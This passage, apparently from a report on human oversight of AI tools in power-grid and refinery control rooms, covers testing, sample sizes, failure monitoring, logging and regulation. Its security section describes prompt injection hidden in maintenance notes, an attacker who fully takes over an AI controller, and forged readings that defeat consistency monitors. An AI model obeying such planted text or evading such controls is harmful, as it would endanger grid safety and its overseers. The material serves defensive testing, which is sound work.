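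PJM's operators made the decision under a written rule. They calculate what would happen if a particular line failed. If that would load another line above 115 per cent of its highest emergency rating, they assume the overloaded line would trip too and repeat the calculation, for up to five failures. If the overloads continue after that, or the calculation has no solution, they treat the case as a possible cascade and order load shedding before anything else fails. They must shed enough load to bring the first overload back below 115 per cent.

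The cascade needed one more failure, which did not happen, so the benefit of the cut depends on how likely that failure was. Cutting 20 MW for 28 minutes withheld about 9 MWh from customers. A cascade that cut off 1,200 MW for three hours would have withheld 3,600 MWh. On those figures, the cut was worthwhile if the chance of the next failure was more than about one in 400. That is a low threshold, though it would be higher for a rule that triggered every week.

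The loss of the substation was unusual, and ReliabilityFirst notes that planning studies do not require companies to reinforce the grid against it. The response, however, was largely routine. A computer could have applied the 115 per cent rule, which does not depend on why the substation failed. PJM (2025) also credits lessons from earlier cascades and regular tests of voltage reduction.

People mattered more for the work the rule did not cover. Staff saw the flash, BGE found the failed insulators, and PJM and BGE worked out which lines to repair first. PJM let BGE choose where to shed load, and a later ReliabilityFirst study found that BGE had chosen the best location. PJM stresses how closely the two companies coordinated to limit the amount shed. They also had more than eight hours between losing the substation and shedding load.

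### Do novel events belong to people?

The best argument for handing a novel event to people is that they can get information from outside the computer's model of the grid. If the model is wrong, more calculation with the same data may only repeat the error, but an operator can telephone the substation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that designers treat variation in human performance as a liability when it is an indispensable asset. On this view, procedures and automation work partly because people adapt them to circumstances their designers did not expect.

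People can also accept responsibility for harming some customers to protect others, and they can do this without making each decision during the event. The people who wrote and approved PJM's rule had already accepted that it might cut off customers who would otherwise have kept their power. Responsibility is therefore a stronger reason for people to control the rules than for them to control every action.

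People also misread novel events, as the crew at Three Mile Island did for more than two hours. Marot and colleagues suggest that new operators can concentrate so hard on making sense of an unusual situation that they miss important new information, while experts can be overconfident and overlook signs that their usual answer is wrong.

Some events happen too fast for operators to exercise judgement. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a fault on one line in Dominion's part of PJM's grid led about 3,800 MW of load to switch to back-up power. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it PJM's largest transfer of this kind and attributes it to how customers' equipment probably responds to voltage disturbances. Operators could deal with the consequences, but they had no chance to approve or stop the transfer. Similar events had occurred in July 2024 and February 2025, so by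 2026 only the size was new. Once a novel event has happened, engineers can prepare for the next one, so the response should not be left to people merely because the first event was a surprise.

The claim also rests partly on an outdated view of machines. A relay can only do what its settings specify, but AI systems now solve many problems unlike those they were trained on. They can also sometimes question a model, as the Claude models in Xia's tests did when they checked customers' meters without being required to. The small models in *OperAItor* often mishandled a leaking drum, so this ability varies between models and tasks. A fair comparison would give AI systems and human crews the same unfamiliar faults, information and time limit.

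Novelty alone is therefore not enough reason to hand an event to people. They have a clear advantage when they have time to investigate and can get evidence that the machine cannot, such as a report from someone in the substation. If they would see only the same faulty data as the machine, the handover adds delay and may bring no benefit.

### A prepared safe state

Sometimes neither the control system nor the operator needs to diagnose the event, because engineers have prepared a condition that is safe whatever the cause. In a refinery, this may mean stopping the feed, removing the heat and releasing pressure to the flare. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. If stopping is expensive but can be delayed for several minutes, a person can decide whether to stop. Operators can also gain time with a few actions that they have practised until they can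 do them without thinking.

A safe state must be reachable from an abnormal condition with equipment that the event is unlikely to have disabled. It must also stay safe for long enough. Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling, which is why the core at Three Mile Island overheated after the reactor shut down.

False signals can make automatic shutdown cost more than the losses it prevents. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs $100,000 and an unhandled novel event costs $10 million. With 430 false signals for each real event, shutting down every time would cost $43 million to avoid a $10 million loss. It makes more sense for the machine to warn the operator first, hand over control if the mismatch persists, and shut down only if nobody has taken control by the deadline.

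A power grid cannot be made safe by switching it off, because a blackout is the harm to be prevented. The nearest thing to a safe state is a wider margin. After losing one of the three lines, operators can halve the flow into the city without knowing why the line failed. The Baltimore cut worked similarly, although choosing its size still required an accurate model of the surviving grid. An AI controller can help by stopping all optional switching and leaving conventional controls in charge, provided those controls do not depend on further commands from it.

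Widening the margin takes time, so it helps in a cascade lasting seconds only if operators or automatic equipment have already done it. Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, for processes that can fail that fast, and concludes that nobody should build such a process if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

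## Testing and approving the arrangement before and after it goes live

A filter, an automatic response and a handover rule can each pass their own tests and still fail when a control room uses them together. A company therefore needs to test the whole arrangement, starting where mistakes can do no harm and moving towards live equipment. Before each test, it should write down which results would stop the release. Otherwise, people who have worked on the project for years can easily explain away a bad result.

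### Five tests in order

| Test | What to measure | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded floods | Critical alarms an operator could reach in time, on average and in the worst flood | The tool hides a critical alarm that the existing system would have shown in time |
| Inject faults that the designers never used | Share of faults that the tool handles correctly or hands over in time | The tool makes matters worse than doing nothing would have |
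| Run silently beside operators | Disagreements with operators, and the delay before each output | The tool misses a danger that operators acted on |
| Drill crews with and without the tool | Time to the first correct action, and how many crews meet the deadline | A crew misses a deadline because it relied on the tool |
| Release one action at a time | Wrong actions, and actions that operators reverse | A command goes outside its approved limits, or wrong actions exceed the agreed number |

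In a replay, alarms should reach the tool with their original timing. If the tool receives the whole log at once, it can use an alarm from the tenth minute to explain one from the first, which no operator could do. The company should also run its existing alarm rules on the same floods for comparison. Khuhro reports that a 2026 panel of grid practitioners also recommended comparing AI with conventional methods to find missed events. The panel wanted separate validation for each use and each grid area, since a good result in one may not carry over to another.

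Replay is much less useful for testing an AI that takes actions, because the recording doesn't change in response to them. Suppose a log shows a line tripping in the sixth minute, and the AI would have reduced the flow on that line in the third. The line might never have tripped, but the recording continues as if the AI had done nothing. An AI that takes actions therefore needs to be tested in a simulator from the start.

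For the second test, people outside the design team should write the fault scenarios and keep them secret. Each scenario is a fair test only once. If the tool fails on a burst pipe and the designers correct it, passing the same test later reveals little about how it would handle an unfamiliar fault. Some scenarios should combine an equipment fault with a failed sensor. In others, the best response should be to do nothing or to shut down early, because otherwise a tool that always acts would score well.

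During silent running, the tool receives live data, but its output goes to a log that operators cannot see. Reviewers later compare its conclusions with the operators' without knowing which is which. A control room with one alarm flood a month will have only six in half a year, so this test is better for finding everyday problems, such as late data or planned maintenance that the tool mistakes for a fault, than for judging how the tool handles floods.

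In the simulator drills, each crew should work through two equally hard sets of scenarios, one with the tool and one without. Half the crews should start with the tool so that practice does not favour either condition. In some scenarios the tool should give wrong advice, and in others it should fail halfway through. Most companies have few crews, so the drills can provide only limited evidence. If six of eight crews are faster with the tool, the evidence is weak, because a result at least that good would happen about one time in seven if the tool made no difference. If all eight are faster, the evidence is much stronger, because that would happen by chance only one time in 256.

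The first automated action released should be easy to undo and common enough to produce evidence quickly, such as starting a standby pump. Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO*, a self-assessment guide for grid operators, similarly helps them choose uses of AI based on the consequences of each use and the maturity of the technology. Releasing one action at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a new problem. But each new action can interact with every earlier one (a fifth action adds four new pairs, for a total of ten), so testers should repeat some earlier tests with all the released actions switched on.

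### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a filter hides none of the 100 critical alarms in a replay. It could still have a miss rate of 3 per cent, because a filter that bad would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 alarms without a miss. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 3 per cent. For n independent cases without a miss, the upper bound p comes from:

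(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly p = 3 / n

| Critical alarms tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A supplier that claims a miss rate below 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 test cases without a miss to support the claim, or about 4,700 if the filter misses one. A control room that receives two critical alarms a week would take 29 years to collect 3,000 cases.

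The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but alarms from the same flood are not. If the 100 alarms came from five floods, and the filter tends to handle a whole flood either well or badly, the effective sample size is closer to five than to 100. The upper bound for five cases is 45 per cent.

Cascades are too rare for this kind of proof. A grid with one serious cascade every ten years would take 30,000 years to have 3,000 of them, and 100 similar grids pooling their records would still take 300 years. A simulator could produce 3,000 cascades quickly, but the result would apply only to the kinds of cascade the simulator can represent, in the proportions its users chose.

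Adding a second filter probably won't much reduce the testing needed to show that few critical alarms are missed. If two filters each miss 3 per cent of critical alarms and their mistakes are independent, only 0.09 per cent get past both. But a flood that causes one filter to miss critical alarms may well cause the other to miss them too, and showing that this seldom happens takes about as many cases as testing the pair directly.

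A company can show that its triage tool has a low miss rate for common faults, but not for real cascades. For cascades, it should rely more on limits that hold even when the tool is wrong, such as a cap on the megawatts an action may disconnect.

### Updates after release

Test results apply only to the version the company tested. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the baseline, the record of a system's approved software and settings kept under NERC's CIP-010 standard. The company's process for approving changes may therefore never detect the update.

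The contract should therefore let the company keep its current version of the tool until it has tested the next. Each new version should go through the replay and a new set of secret faults, and the count of cases without a miss should restart at zero. A new line or revised alarm settings can make even an unchanged tool less accurate, so the company should also test it regularly on recent alarm floods.

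Khuhro's panel wanted operators' feedback to guide development but opposed continually retraining a model on the live state of the grid, because a control room needs reproducible, validated results. If the model changed every night, no single version would be in use long enough to build up 3,000 cases.

### When the tool stops working

An AI tool can fail without alerting operators, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did in 2003. For the alarm processor, NERC suggests a "heartbeat", which is a signal the program sends at regular intervals, or a "watchdog", which is a separate monitor that raises an alarm when the signal stops.

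An AI tool can keep sending a heartbeat while producing nothing useful, so it needs its own version of the regular test alarm described earlier. The watchdog could send it a small artificial flood of alarms from a simulated substation and check that it produces the right summary. Testers should also freeze the program, slow it down and make it repeat an old answer, and measure how long operators take to notice. The release should stop if they take longer than the shortest spare time for which they would depend on the tool.

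Losing data can be more dangerous than losing the tool. A line that last read 90 MW before its data link failed could now be carrying 150 MW. Khuhro reports PNNL's warning that stale data can lead AI agents to invalid answers and potentially cause cascading failures. Testers should cut the data links one at a time, and also the connection to the AI model if an outside company hosts it. The tool should mark the missing values as unknown and withdraw any recommendation that depends on them. Presenting even one old value as current should stop the release.

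If the filter fails during an alarm flood, the desk should return to the conventional alarm list with fixed priorities rather than show every hidden message at once. Crews should already have practised using that list.

An AI that takes actions can also fail partway through one, for instance by cutting generation and then crashing before it disconnects customers. Testers should therefore interrupt every multi-step action after each step, and a simple, separate controller should then finish or reverse the action.

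Crews and support staff should regularly practise working without the tool. According to FERC, a task force urged NERC to require training for grid operators, as well as IT support staff and supervisors, in recognising and responding to abnormal behaviour of automation systems.

### Forged measurements and hijacked agents

An attacker who forges measurements can make a dangerous grid look safe. Suppose the city draws 300 MW through its three lines, which is over the safe total of 280 MW. The attacker changes the readings to show 80 MW on each line and a demand of 240 MW. The lines still appear to share the load equally, and their flows still add up to the demand, so a monitor that checks whether these relations hold would not detect the forgery. But readings from the power stations at the other end would still show 300 MW, so the attacker would have to forge those too.

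Testers can measure how well the tool resists manipulated data by counting how many separate data sources they must control before it takes or recommends a harmful action. Sources that share a computer or a password should count as one. If controlling one source is enough, the tool should not be released.

Language models give attackers another way to interfere, because instructions hidden in the text a model reads can change its advice. An attacker might add a sentence to a maintenance note telling the model to ignore overloads on line 3. Testers should plant such instructions in alarm descriptions, equipment names and manuals. The model should treat them as data, so if they change its advice, the release should stop.

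When testing an AI that can send commands, testers should assume that an attacker has taken it over completely. They replace the AI with a program that uses the same access to do as much harm as it can. Checking each command separately isn't enough, because many permitted commands can add up to a harmful change. Suppose the AI may change generation by up to 20 MW per command and can send a command every 30 seconds. If operators need five minutes to notice the attack and cut off access, the attacker can send ten commands and change generation by 200 MW. Limiting the total change to 20 MW an hour would hold the attacker to 20 MW in that time.

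The release should stop if the hostile program can start a cascade, disable protection or alter the log. Operators also need a way to disconnect the AI without going through any computer it can control, and testers should time how long disconnecting it takes.

### Reconstructing a decision

After an incident, investigators need to know what the tool did and why. Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (2026) reports one expert's judgement, published in October, that most electricity companies would be unable to work out afterwards which information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. No survey supports the claim that this is true of most companies, so it serves only as a warning.

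Swidey, whose company sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, makes a similar claim about tools that sort security alerts. If a tool reduces 10,000 daily events to 500, an auditor may ask why it dismissed the other 9,500. By then, the model may have been retrained three times and its training data deleted. Swidey therefore wants each decision's inputs, logic and output recorded when it is made, in a form that nobody can alter.

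For the cooling-pump failure at the refinery, the log might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Data the tool read | Tank level 41 per cent and falling, measured at 14:01:58 |
| Versions in use | AI model, its instructions, alarm rules and plant model |
| Alarms it hid | Seven, grouped under the pump failure |
| Proposals and checks | Start the standby pump: rejected because the tank level was falling |
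| Commands and results | Cut the heat by 30 per cent at 14:02:00; the heater confirmed at 14:02:06 |
| What the operator saw and did | The handover message appeared at 14:02:10; the operator took control at 14:05:20 |

Keeping the inputs and model versions lets investigators rerun the decision. A rerun is better evidence than an explanation the model writes afterwards, which may sound plausible without describing how it reached the decision. Some models give different answers to the same input, so the log must also keep the original output. If an outside company runs the model, the contract should require it to keep old versions available.

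A company can test its log by choosing 20 past decisions at random and asking an engineer who was not involved to reconstruct them from the log. One failure is a good reason to stop a release. Even if the engineer reconstructs all 20, the share of decisions that nobody could reconstruct may still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### What the rules require of human oversight

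In North America, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires grid companies to put certified operators in the real-time positions that control the main grid. People without a certificate may do reliability-related tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. The standard does not mention software, so it leaves open whether an operator must approve an AI's commands and how anyone could supervise a program that acts faster than a person can read.

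NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires each company to have a systematic training programme based on a list of its real-time tasks. If an AI takes over part of a task, the company should revise its training to include checking the AI and working without it.

NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* requires an alarm-processor monitor, as does NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* for reliability coordinators. A company can offer system specifications as evidence of the monitor, so compliance alone does not prove that anyone has tested it. The requirement applies specifically to the alarm processor, so if a separate AI filter freezes while the processor keeps working, the required monitor may not detect it.

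New York's regulator is still collecting information through an audit of AI use by electricity, gas and water companies, which it launched on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the order gave the companies 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the regulator will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI.

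The order defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Taken literally, that definition could include contingency analysis and perhaps even a protective relay. An inventory can show where companies already depend on AI, but it does not determine which actions need a person's approval.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about oversight. It requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and to be designed so that people can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. It does not require a person to approve every action or set a minimum time that people must be given to respond. A company could therefore comply by providing a stop button that nobody could press in time during a fast cascade, unless regulators interpret effective oversight more strictly.

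These duties will apply later than planned. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* reported in June 2026 that the EU Council had approved changes to the rules. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the new date for critical infrastructure as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. Another law firm, McCann FitzGerald, notes in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the duties are otherwise unchanged and advises companies to use the extra time to prepare.

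Whether a control-room tool counts as high-risk is less clear. McCann FitzGerald describes the critical-infrastructure category as narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once, including being intended for use as a "safety component". Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) adds that even a listed use is exempt if it presents no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission gives examples in its draft guidelines, but they are not exhaustive and it may update them.

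An AI that disconnects equipment to prevent damage probably belongs in the high-risk category. A supplier could argue that an alarm summariser is only an information tool, even though operators in an alarm flood may depend on it to find the one alarm that contradicts the obvious explanation. A company that uses a summariser should base its testing on what would happen if that alarm were left out, whichever legal category the tool falls into.
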